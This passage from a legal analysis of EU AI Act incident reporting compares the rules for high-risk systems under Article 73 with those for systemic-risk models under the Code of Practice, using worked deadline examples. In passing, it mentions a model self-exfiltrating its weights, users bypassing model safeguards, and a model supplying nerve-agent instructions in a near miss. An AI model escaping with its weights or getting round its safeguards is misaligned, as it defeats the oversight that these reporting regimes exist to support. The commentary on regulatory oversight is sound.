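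The draft is also unclear about whose obligations count. Under paragraph 9, the provider itself must be subject to the equivalent law. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system meets this condition, because DORA applies to banks. A software firm that sells the same kind of system to banks may not, and would then have to report all four kinds of harm. The draft's passage on DORA refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", which makes no sense. AFME's proposed replacement, systems "deployed by financial entities", would be clearer, but it would extend the exemption to outside suppliers, which the wording of Article 73 does not support.

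The Commission gives four examples of what would remain reportable in these sectors. In one, a loan model uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. In another, a risk-scoring tool infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums. In the two infrastructure examples, one system delays pipe replacement in certain ethnic neighbourhoods and another cuts power to low-income areas first. The last example is doubtful because none of the equality directives prohibits discrimination by income. The Commission would have to identify another obligation that the power company had breached, or show that the cuts also disadvantaged an ethnic group.

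A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights trigger additional AI Act reports. Most Article 73 reports about other Annex III systems will probably also concern fundamental rights, even without an exemption, because the typical harm in education, employment, law enforcement, migration and justice is an unlawful rejection or a wrongful suspicion. Emergency dispatch is one of the few Annex III uses where an error can easily kill someone and the draft does not clearly apply an exemption. Authorities that receive reports about fundamental rights will often have to pass them on to equality bodies and similar institutions.

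Under the draft threshold for point (c), a bank that provides its own credit-scoring system would therefore have to report only large-scale infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73.

### Infringements through someone else's system

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, but the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models apply the article's four kinds of harm to models as well. On that reading, a systemic-risk model can also have a point (c) incident. Protecting fundamental rights is part of the reason for regulating these models. Foo (2025) reports in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* that the Commission describes them as models that could have a significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

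Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice also covers rights infringements. According to act legal, signatories have 15 days to make an initial report of one, as they do for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The Code does not require the infringement to be large-scale, and the Commission's draft threshold does not apply because the draft covers only high-risk systems. On paper, providers of systemic-risk models therefore have a broader duty to report rights infringements than providers of high-risk systems.

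Taken literally, that duty would be unworkable. Under the GDPR's accuracy rule, a chatbot's false statement about a real person may be an infringement, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could make thousands of such statements a day. The AI Office surely does not want a report on each one, but it should tell providers where the threshold is.

Other infringements are almost invisible to the model provider. AFME describes a recruiting system that a company built on someone else's general-purpose model. An update to the model introduces a bias, and the system starts to exclude or mark down candidates from a particular group. The model provider may see some of the requests that pass through its servers, but it does not know who got an interview. If it released the model for download, it may not even see the requests.

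The model provider will usually have to learn of the problem from others. Under the Code, signatories should follow sources such as media reports and incident databases, and make it easy for companies that build on their models to report problems. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model, so that the system provider gets the information and help it needs to comply. It does not require the system provider to report biased results to the supplier. A sensible contract would include that requirement, particularly because one model update can affect hundreds of products at once.

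A model provider that learns of the bias is not exempt from reporting it just because the employer made the hiring decisions. Point (c) requires an infringement but does not specify who must have committed it. If the candidates would have been shortlisted without the update, the model at least indirectly led to the infringement. A duty to report does not make the model provider liable for discrimination.

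The decision is simpler when the model provider itself breaks the law. If a model reveals someone's medical details from its training data, the provider may have infringed the GDPR directly, and it can investigate without waiting for a customer.

### Should rights infringements count as incidents?

Industry's main objection is that reports about fundamental rights would duplicate reports under the GDPR. AFME makes this argument and wants the exemption for equivalent reporting to cover fundamental-rights reports too. The 2024 commentary also warned of "notification overload" for companies subject to several laws. The concern is reasonable when personal data leaks through an AI system, because the GDPR already requires the company to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours.

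The objection is much weaker for discrimination. The GDPR's duty to notify applies to personal data breaches, which are failures of security such as leaks, losses and unauthorised changes. The CV sorter that marks down career breaks had no such failure, and the equality directives do not require employers to report themselves, so without point (c) nobody would have to tell any authority about the 480 women.

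*Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), by Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, opposes merging Article 73 reports with GDPR notifications. It argues that providers should report to every relevant authority themselves, so that the system does not depend on authorities passing information to each other. That worry is reasonable, but a single form sent to several authorities at once would address it at less cost to companies. AFME supports a "report once" principle, so the two sides could agree on the form even if they disagree about its contents. The legislators did not change the limits in Article 73 when they amended the Act in July 2026.

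Another objection is that incident reporting suits sudden, visible events, such as a plane's engine failing. Discrimination by software is often a gradual pattern with no obvious starting point, and whether it is unlawful can be disputed. Companies that fear lawsuits may conclude they have seen no infringement, while cautious ones may report every statistical gap. A clear factual trigger for reporting would help with both problems, though it probably wouldn't solve them.

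But the difficulty of detecting discrimination is also the best argument for including it. A patient who receives the wrong dose usually falls ill, and a doctor may work out why. A woman the CV sorter rejects never sees the other applications, and the employer sees too few to recognise the pattern. The provider may be the only party that can detect it, so a system that relied on complaints would miss many of the most important cases.

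The weakness of this argument is that a provider can avoid awareness by not measuring. Other parts of the Act discourage this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias and monitor how their systems perform after sale, so ignorance can itself be a violation. Those duties will matter as much as the wording of point (c), because a firm that never compares how its tool treats men and women will not find any discrimination to report.

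## Reporting a high-risk system to a national authority

The Article 73 procedure begins when someone, usually the deployer, notices the harm, and ends when a national authority takes measures. No provider has had to follow it yet, so the article's wording and the Commission's draft guidance are the main guides to how it will work.

### From the deployer to the provider

Deployers, such as an ambulance service or an employer, will usually learn that an AI system has harmed someone before its provider does. Article 26(5) therefore requires them to inform both the provider and the authority immediately, which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. The authority may know about a death before the provider has filed a report, so it is risky for the provider not to report it.

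If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the provider's duties under Article 73 pass to the deployer, as far as they fit its situation. The Commission would treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. This is harsh on deployers. An ambulance service that emails its supplier on Saturday morning and hears nothing by Sunday would have to report on software it cannot inspect. It could describe what happened but could hardly investigate why. Buyers of high-risk systems should ask for an emergency contact who answers at weekends.

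Article 26(5) also imposes a second duty, which applies even if no harm has occurred. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Authorities will therefore learn of some near misses that Article 73 does not cover.

### The deadlines and what starts them

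The provider must report as soon as it knows enough about the cause. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day someone became aware of the incident. The EU AI Act sets these limits:

| Serious incident | When the provider must report | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death | As soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days |
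| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |
| Anything else | Immediately after it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |

Providers should not delay a report until the outer limit. A company that concludes on day 3 that its system probably injured someone is late if it reports on day 15. The threshold is lower for deaths, where suspecting a link to the system is enough.

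The Act is unclear about whose awareness counts. Each time limit runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This could mean that the provider's time starts running when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the deployer doesn't tell the provider. Or it could mean that the deployer's awareness counts only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. The Commission's draft supports both readings. Its list of the three limits refers to the provider's awareness, but its discussion of critical infrastructure refers to the awareness of the "provider/deployer".

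The more sensible reading is that the time limit runs from when the provider itself learns of the incident, since nobody can report an event they have not heard of. This reading also explains the words "where applicable". But until the Commission or a court confirms it, a cautious provider will count from the day the deployer knew. The difference is large for a two-day limit, because a deployer that takes the full 24 hours to tell the provider has used up half the time.

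Weekends count toward the reporting deadlines. Under Regulation 1182/71, the EU's general law on time limits, the day the provider becomes aware of the incident does not count, and a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs until the end of the next working day. A period of two days or more must also include at least two working days. These rules extend only the latest date for reporting, so a provider that already suspects on Friday that its system caused a death should not wait until Monday to report it.

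### Widespread infringements

A widespread infringement is an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting individuals and that harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests in several countries. Article 3(61) describes two situations:

- The harm affects people in at least two member states other than the one where the act took place, where the provider or its representative is based, or where the deployer is based if the deployer committed the infringement.
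- The same operator commits infringements with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, in at least three member states at the same time.

The definition has neither "and" nor "or" between these two situations. They are almost certainly alternatives, because the nearly identical definition in the EU's 2017 regulation on consumer protection cooperation uses "or".

The Commission interprets "collective interests" as interests that a group of people share, such as environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. It would count any act or omission causally related to the high-risk system.

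Suppose the maker of the CV sorter is based in Ireland and sells to employers in Ireland, France and Italy. Its tool marks down applicants with career breaks and so rejects women in all three countries. If equal treatment is a collective interest, which seems likely, the harm affects people in two member states other than Ireland, and the reporting deadline falls from 15 days to two. The firm would then have two days to make what may be the hardest legal judgment in the procedure. The two-day deadline may well apply most often to such cases, because few disruptions of critical infrastructure would be reportable under the Commission's draft.

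### Where to report and what to include

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, except for systems whose reports go to the AI Office. If the provider does not know the exact location, the Commission would have it report to the authority of the member state where the deployer has its place of business.

Article 73 does not provide for a lead authority, so if the same fault harms people in five countries, the provider must report to five authorities. Companies used to other EU reporting laws may not expect this. CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, points out that supervision under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR mostly follows a company's place of establishment, so a company typically deals with one member state.

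If necessary to meet the deadline, the provider may send an incomplete initial report and follow it with a complete one. Neither the Act nor the Commission's draft guidance sets a deadline for the complete report. This is a weakness, because a provider could meet the ten-day limit with half a page and then investigate for a year. The final guidance could borrow from NIS2, which requires a final report within a month of the main notification.

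Article 73 does not list what a report must contain, and the Commission's template is still provisional. Whatever the final form looks like, the article's own tests determine most of what an authority needs to know:

- which system, and which version of it, was in use, and who the provider and deployer are
- what happened, when and in which countries
- which of the four kinds of harm followed
- when the deployer and the provider each became aware
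- why the provider thinks a causal link is likely, or only suspects one
- what the provider has changed since, or plans to change.

The dates of awareness deserve particular care, because they determine whether the report was on time.

### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authorities and, where relevant, with the notified body (the organisation that certified the system). The Commission would require the provider to respond to them within 24 hours.

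Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. The article mentions only investigations, but the Commission's draft applies the rule to any change that could impair the authorities' assessment. Its examples include updating the software of the components involved, replacing hardware, changing settings, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and editing log files.

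The same paragraph of the Act requires the provider both to correct the fault and to protect the evidence, and these duties can conflict. Suppose a dispatch system ranks some heart attacks as minor complaints. Another patient could die before the system is fixed, but the fix replaces the version that made the mistake. Unless someone kept a copy of that version, investigators may never be able to reproduce the error.

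The conflict is manageable because the provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission, and the Act sets no waiting period. A provider can save a copy of the faulty version with its settings, logs and the inputs from the call, send the authority a short notice, and install the fix the same afternoon. If that takes too long, the deployer can switch off the ranking and let dispatchers prioritise calls themselves.

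Routine updates are a bigger danger because an automatic update can erase the evidence before anyone at the provider has heard of the incident. Many providers update their software every few days, and some systems depend on a model that another company updates on its own schedule. A provider avoids this problem if it keeps every released version and can freeze updates for one customer. This may not be possible when the provider calls another company's model over the internet, unless its contract requires the supplier to keep old versions available.

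The prohibition on altering the system probably applies before the provider reports the incident, because it covers "any investigation" and would be pointless if providers could destroy the evidence first. A provider might still argue that it was free to alter the system on day 2 if it reported on day 9, since Article 73(6) describes investigations "following the reporting" of an incident. Filing the initial report before changing anything avoids the dispute.

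### The authority's seven days

The market surveillance authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the notification. For these measures, the Act refers to Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which requires authorities to prohibit the sale of products that present a serious risk, or to have them withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would remove the risk.

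Seven days is little time to assess an AI system, especially from an incomplete report. But the authority does not have to act every time. Article 73(11) requires authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents "whether or not they have taken action", so the legislators expected that they would sometimes take none. In many cases, the sensible response within a week will be to check that the provider has contained the danger and ask for more data.

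### A death in March 2028

Suppose a Danish company launches an AI system in January 2028 that ranks emergency calls, and a Belgian ambulance service buys it. On the evening of Monday 6 March, a woman calls about nausea and exhaustion. She is having a heart attack, but the system ranks her call as low priority. The ambulance arrives after 55 minutes, and she dies. If everyone does their job, the case could proceed like this:

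| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tue 7 March | A supervisor reviews the call and sees the ranking. The deployer is now aware. |
| Wed 8 March | Within 24 hours, the ambulance service informs the company and then the Belgian authority. It stops using the rankings. The company is now aware, and suspects a causal link. |
| Thu 9 March | The company saves the faulty version and the logs. It files an incomplete initial report, which includes notice of a planned fix. |
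| Fri 10 March | The company installs the fix. |
| Thu 16 March | The authority's seven days end. |
| Fri 17 March | The outer limit ends, if the deployer's awareness counts. |
| Mon 20 March | The outer limit ends, if only the provider's awareness counts. (The tenth day is a Saturday.) |
| Thu 20 April | The company files the complete report: the system gave too little weight to heart-attack symptoms other than chest pain. |

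The most likely failure is that the ambulance service tells the company too late, because public services often review a death internally before they call a supplier. If the service finishes its review first and tells the company on 28 March, the service is almost three weeks late. On the strict reading, the company's deadline passed on 17 March, before it knew that anyone had died, but on the more sensible reading it has until 7 April. In both cases, the faulty system may have kept ranking calls for three weeks, and an update may have replaced the version that failed.

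The case also becomes harder if it crosses borders. On 14 March, the company searches its logs for similar calls and finds that a man in the Netherlands died in the same way. It now has to report to the Dutch authority as well. It also has to decide whether this is a widespread infringement, since the fault has harmed people in two member states other than Denmark. It may well be one if the fault breaches the Act's accuracy requirements and public health is the collective interest at stake, and the company then has two days to report. A provider that investigates every country before reporting to any of them will probably miss the deadline.

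The parties may also dispute the cause. The company might argue that the ambulance got stuck in traffic, that the dispatcher should have recognised the symptoms, or that the woman would have died anyway. Any of these could be true, but none justifies delay, because Article 73(4) requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a causal relationship. The company can explain its doubts in the report. Its lawyers may still hesitate, because no rule in Article 73 prevents a report from being treated as an admission of liability. A report that sticks to facts ("the system ranked the call as low priority at 19:42") reduces that risk.

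The company could reasonably decide not to report if it ruled out the link in time, for example because the logs showed that the system was offline that evening and the dispatcher ranked the call alone. It should then keep those logs, since the authority has already heard about the death from the ambulance service.

### Reports under other EU laws

An AI incident can trigger other reports, usually with shorter deadlines:

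| Law | What triggers a report | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach | Within 72 hours |
| NIS2 Directive | A significant incident affecting an essential or important entity | Early warning within 24 hours |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could do so | Within 24 hours |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major IT incident at a financial company | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware of it |

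NIS2 also requires a fuller notification within 72 hours. DORA has its own standard forms, which the Commission set out in Regulation 2025/302.

These laws mostly bind whoever runs the service or controls the data, which in AI cases is often the deployer, while Article 73 binds the provider. One event can therefore lead two companies to report to three or four authorities. In the Belgian case, the woman's death alone would not require a report under any of the four laws in the table. But if a hacker had tampered with the rankings and copied callers' medical details, the ambulance service would have to notify the data-protection authority by 10 March. If NIS2 applies to the service, it would also owe an early warning by 8 March and a notification by 10 March. The Danish company's report under the AI Act would be due last. The ambulance service and the Danish company should agree on one dated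 record of the facts, because contradictions between their reports would make the authorities suspicious.

Article 73 reduces duplicate reporting where it limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights. It sets no such limit for other products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys. In its draft, the Commission accepts that providers of these products may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the product's own safety law.

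### The proposed single entry point

The Commission has proposed that companies report several kinds of incident through one website. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the site, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a broader bill separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which became law in July 2026.

The proposal does not cover the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the affected laws as NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the Cyber Resilience Act and eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification. In its position paper *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE asks legislators to add the AI Act.

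In October 2026 the Council, which represents national governments in the legislative process, agreed to replace the EU-level portal with one national entry point in each member state and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, adds that the Council still wants a harmonised framework for notifications, including across borders. Neither article mentions AI Act reports.

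The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiating only once the Parliament has its own position, which may take a while. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 update from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament has paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is divided.

Adding the AI Act to the bill would be worthwhile, particularly for deployers that already report under NIS2 or the GDPR. National entry points would fit Article 73 reasonably well, since its reports already go to the country where the incident occurred. But they would do little for a provider whose system fails in several countries, unless the cross-border notification rules also allowed it to file one report for all of them.

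## Reporting a systemic-risk model to the AI Office

One sentence of the Act, Article 55(1)(c), requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the text.

Article 55 contains very little of the procedure that Article 73 sets out for high-risk systems. It requires providers to report without undue delay, but it gives no number of days and no starting point for counting them. It has no rules on incomplete first reports or preserving evidence, and it sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond. A provider and a regulator could easily disagree about whether three weeks is an undue delay.

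Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice fills most of these gaps for companies that have signed the Code. Its four measures cover how signatories find incidents, what they report, when they report it and how long they keep records. One of the Code's vice-chairs has put an unofficial copy of the full text online (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*).

### Finding out about incidents

Because model providers usually learn of harm from others, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easy for users, and for companies that build on or modify the model, to report incidents to the signatory or directly to the authorities.

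Signatories must also consider the monitoring methods listed in Measure 3.5, which include anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws), searches of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. They need only consider these methods, so a signatory that decides against bug bounties does not breach the Code. But a signatory that runs its own products on its model, such as a chatbot, must monitor the model in those products.

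The AI Office can learn of incidents that a provider does not report. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. But Article 55 requires only the provider to report, whereas deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the provider and the authority.

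Signatories to the Code are also expected to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider hears of an incident. For example, if a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and learns of a user's death after 40, it can no longer check what its model wrote. But keeping every conversation indefinitely would conflict with the GDPR, which requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The Code does not specify how long to keep ordinary logs, so each provider has to set its own retention period.

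### What a report contains

Under Measure 9.2, the first report must cover seven points:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material shows the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or plans to do in response
- what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do.

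The final report adds a root cause analysis and any pattern from the provider's monitoring that is probably connected to the incident. The analysis describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

Asking a company to make a recommendation to the authorities is unusual, but it makes sense here. A provider that discovers a new way to bypass its model's safeguards may know that the same method works on competitors' models. The AI Office can warn those competitors, and the provider may be the only one able to suggest it.

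Signatories report all this to the best of their knowledge and must record what they do not yet know. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident is. They may redact information only as far as other EU law requires, for example to protect a victim's personal data. Trade secrets probably do not justify redaction, since Article 55(3) already puts them under the Act's confidentiality rules.

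### Deadlines for the first report

Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines, which depend on what the model's involvement led to:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of the model's weights, or parameters
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

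As under Article 73, a reasonably likely causal link is enough to require a report. The deadlines are also outer limits, because Commitment 9 repeats the Act's phrase "without undue delay".

The Code sets the same deadlines as Article 73 for reporting infrastructure disruption, deaths and most other harms, but it has no shorter deadline for widespread infringements. A signatory whose model contributed to discrimination in several countries therefore has 15 days to report it, rather than the two days Article 73 sets.

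The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73, and it may be broader than the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which mention breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Measure 9.3 covers any serious breach that the model's involvement led to. On its face, this includes a criminal using the model to attack an unrelated company. The measure does not define "serious". As criminals use AI in more of their attacks, its meaning could determine whether the AI Office receives a few such reports a year or several a day.

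The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose newspapers report on 1 June that a man died after months of conversations with a chatbot they do not name. On 20 June, his family's lawyer tells a model provider that the chatbot ran on its model. The provider then has until 30 June to report. This rule is clearer than the one in Article 73, where the deployer's awareness might count too. Its weakness is that a provider gains time by not asking whether its model was involved, although the duty to follow media reports makes not asking harder to defend.

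The wording causes a problem when a provider knows that its model was involved but not whether it caused the harm. A provider may know at once that a man used its chatbot before he died, and only on day 12 find messages suggesting that the chatbot contributed to his death. On a literal reading, the ten-day deadline expired before the provider had any reason to report. The Code allows for "exceptional circumstances", which might cover this case, but filing early and marking the cause as unknown would be safer.

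The deadlines in Measure 9.3 are probably in calendar days, including weekends, because the measure uses "days" while the Code uses "business days" elsewhere. The EU's general law on time limits extends Article 73 deadlines that end on a weekend, but it may not apply to the Code, which is voluntary.

### Follow-up and final reports

The signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

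Suppose a provider discovers on Monday 3 May 2027 that an attacker has copied its model's weights. The provider's first report is due by Saturday 8 May. If it files that report on Friday 7 May, updates are due by 4 June and 2 July. If the incident is resolved on 9 July, the final report is due by 7 September.

The theft can count as resolved even though nobody can undo it. Under the Code's glossary, an incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to rectify the harm "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The provider might close the security hole, assess what the thief could do with the model, and help the authorities prepare for it. The provider decides when it has done enough, and declaring the incident resolved ends the four-weekly updates, so the AI Office should check such declarations carefully.

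The reporting rules for systemic-risk models are better than those for high-risk systems, whose providers have no fixed deadline for a complete report. They also require more work from providers and the AI Office. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. With that many models, the AI Office would need far more staff to read the updates. The Code reduces the volume of reporting a little by letting signatories add similar incidents to the report on the first one, provided they meet the first incident's deadlines.

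Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years from its date or the date of the incident, whichever is later. For example, they would have to keep a root cause analysis dated 7 September 2027 until September 2032.

Commitment 9 has no equivalent of Article 73(6), the rule that protects evidence, so a signatory may replace a faulty model without telling the AI Office first. Discarding the old version would still be unwise, because the root cause analysis has to explain the outputs, and the signatory may need the old version to reproduce them.

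### How the two reporting forms differ

The Commission said its form for model incidents would promote consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Digital Policy Alert describes the form as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), so a provider can probably report in another format if the content is complete.

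The form follows the nine points of Commitment 9, most of which call for a description in the provider's own words. The European Commission's form for high-risk systems looks more like a product-safety form, with tick boxes and reference numbers. The main differences are:

The high-risk form has fields for whether a report is initial, a follow-up or final, and for when the next one will arrive. The form for systemic-risk models lacks a clear field for this, which act legal would expect because signatories report in stages. Providers can instead state the status at the top of the report.

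Both forms ask when the incident happened. The high-risk form also asks when someone detected it and when the "manufacturer" became aware that it was reportable. Asking for that last date could encourage providers to count the reporting deadline from when their lawyers conclude that the incident is reportable, instead of from when they learned the facts. Commitment 9 does not require any date of awareness, so the AI Office cannot tell whether a report was on time.

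**Identification.** The high-risk form has fields for the system's registration number in the EU database, serial and batch numbers, and software and firmware versions. Under Commitment 9, a provider identifies only "the model involved". In the Code's glossary, "model" refers to the relevant version, so a provider should give the exact version and not just the product name.

The high-risk form has a box for each kind of harm in Article 3(49), another for "all other reportable incidents", and a field for the number of users affected. That number is a poor measure of the harm a hiring tool does, because its users are employers, not the applicants it harms. Under Commitment 9, providers report the victim or affected group, which is more useful.

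Providers report the root cause on both forms. For models, the provider must also describe the inputs and outputs and any failure of its safeguards. On the high-risk form, the provider instead states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.

The high-risk form includes a question about which authorities have already received a report of the incident, and under which law. Commitment 9 does not require this information, although one cyberattack could easily trigger reports under several laws.

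A provider of a high-risk system can close a case with a final report that explains why the incident was not reportable. Commitment 9 does not give providers of systemic-risk models this option. The Commission should add it to the model form, because providers will report doubtful events sooner if they can easily correct themselves later.

### "Not an admission of wrongdoing"

The Code's Safety and Security chapter states that "the reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to make companies less afraid to report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that providers have an incentive to argue that an ambiguous event falls below the threshold, because filing a report looks like conceding fault.

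The protection is modest because the sentence is in the chapter's recitals, where the signatories "recognise" the principle. It does not oblige a court to ignore a report, and it contains no promise from the Commission. Even if reporting is not itself an admission, a root cause analysis that describes how a safeguard failed could help a victim's lawyer or suggest that the provider neglected its other duties under Article 55. The law firm act legal compares the principle to data-breach notifications under the GDPR, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

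The high-risk form has a similar disclaimer. According to the European Commission's text, submitting the form is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. Article 73 contains no such protection, and the disclaimer has no more legal force than the form.

### Near misses in the Code

Signatories of the Code do not have to report near misses as such, because the deadlines in Measure 9.3 apply only once one of the listed outcomes has occurred or is reasonably suspected. They do have to take near misses into account in managing their risks:

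- **Measure 1.3** concerns the Safety and Security Framework, a company's general plan for managing systemic risks. Signatories must reassess it if near misses give them reasonable grounds to believe that the plan is no longer adequate.
- **Measure 2.1** requires signatories to consider information about near misses when they identify the risks of a model.
- **Measure 7.6** concerns the Model Report, in which a company explains to the AI Office why a particular model's risks are acceptable. Signatories must update it if a near miss materially undermines that explanation.

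Hennis rightly concludes from these measures that tracking has a much lower threshold than reporting. However, the claim that the Code mentions near misses only three times leaves out Measure 9.2, which gives near-miss data as an example of the patterns to include in an incident report. If a model contributes to a death and the provider has seen 40 similar conversations that ended harmlessly, the final report should mention those conversations.

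Suppose a model gives a user working instructions for making a nerve agent, and the police arrest him before he hurts anyone. None of the listed harms has occurred, so the provider does not have to file an incident report. But the model's safeguards have failed, and if the Model Report relied on them, the provider must update the Model Report and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. The provider can submit it up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts a delay and receives an interim report.

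The AI Office may therefore learn of serious near misses, but perhaps not quickly. The Code requires only that the provider complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time", which could be months for a full risk assessment. A short notice of the most dangerous near misses, due within 15 days, would warn the AI Office much earlier and require little work from providers.

Measures 1.3 and 7.6 also cover near misses involving "similar" models, which can include competitors' models. A provider that reads about a competitor's near miss has to consider whether its own model could fail in the same way. Providers can only learn from each other like this if companies publish their near misses, which the Code does not require.

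### Providers that have not signed the Code

Providers that have not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised EU standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A non-signatory must therefore first convince the Commission that its own procedure is adequate, rather than show that it follows Commitment 9, as a signatory can.

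The Act does not define "adequate". The Commission will probably judge adequacy against Commitment 9, because it has already assessed the Code as adequate. A non-signatory should therefore have a written procedure that covers the same points (who looks for incidents, who decides whether to report, by when, and which records the company keeps) and explain each departure from the Code. The procedure can be simpler than the Code's. For example, a single three-day deadline would be stricter than the Code for every incident except disruptions of critical infrastructure.

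Non-signatories should prepare this explanation before an incident happens. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

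### The two procedures compared

Article 73 is stricter than the Code at the start, because its deadlines are binding law and providers must often report immediately, but the Code is stricter after the first report.

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Article 55 and the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadlines | The Act | The Code; the Act says only "without undue delay" |
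| Time runs from | Awareness of the incident by the provider or, where applicable, the deployer | The provider's awareness that its model was involved |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate category |
| Other rights infringements; serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
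| Updates | No fixed interval | At least every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Final report | No fixed deadline | Within 60 days of resolution |
| Authority's response | Appropriate measures within 7 days | No deadline in Article 55 |
| Contents | Not listed in the Act; the provisional form asks for the system, the harm, the cause and corrective actions | Nine points, including inputs and outputs, failed safeguards and recommendations to the authorities |
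| Near misses | Not reportable | Not reportable alone, but relevant patterns belong in incident reports |
| Evidence | Provider informs authorities before an investigation that could affect it | No equivalent rule in Commitment 9 |
| Keeping records | No period in Article 73 | At least 5 years |

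## Choosing the recipient when a system runs on a general-purpose model

Many high-risk systems will run on general-purpose models, so one event can trigger both reporting duties. Suppose an update to a language model makes a CV sorter mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names. The firm that sells the sorter has to report under Article 73, because its system rejected the applicants. The model's developer may also have to report it under Article 55, because its update caused the rejections.

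Each provider applies its own test. The firm must report even if the fault was in a component it bought, since its system still led to the harm. The model company must report only if its model is classified as posing systemic risk and contributed to the harm. If the firm's own code had sorted the model's scores in the wrong order, only the firm would have to report.

One company may also have to file both reports. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system to others. An exception covers some purely internal uses, but not those of systemic-risk models. A developer that never sells its model separately therefore still has a duty to report as the model's provider.

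Incident reports about models always go to the AI Office. For high-risk systems, the recipient now depends on who made the model and where the system runs.

### Systems that only the AI Office supervises

The original Article 75(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, already let the AI Office "monitor and supervise" systems whose provider had also developed the model. It did not exclude national authorities. The version in force since July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

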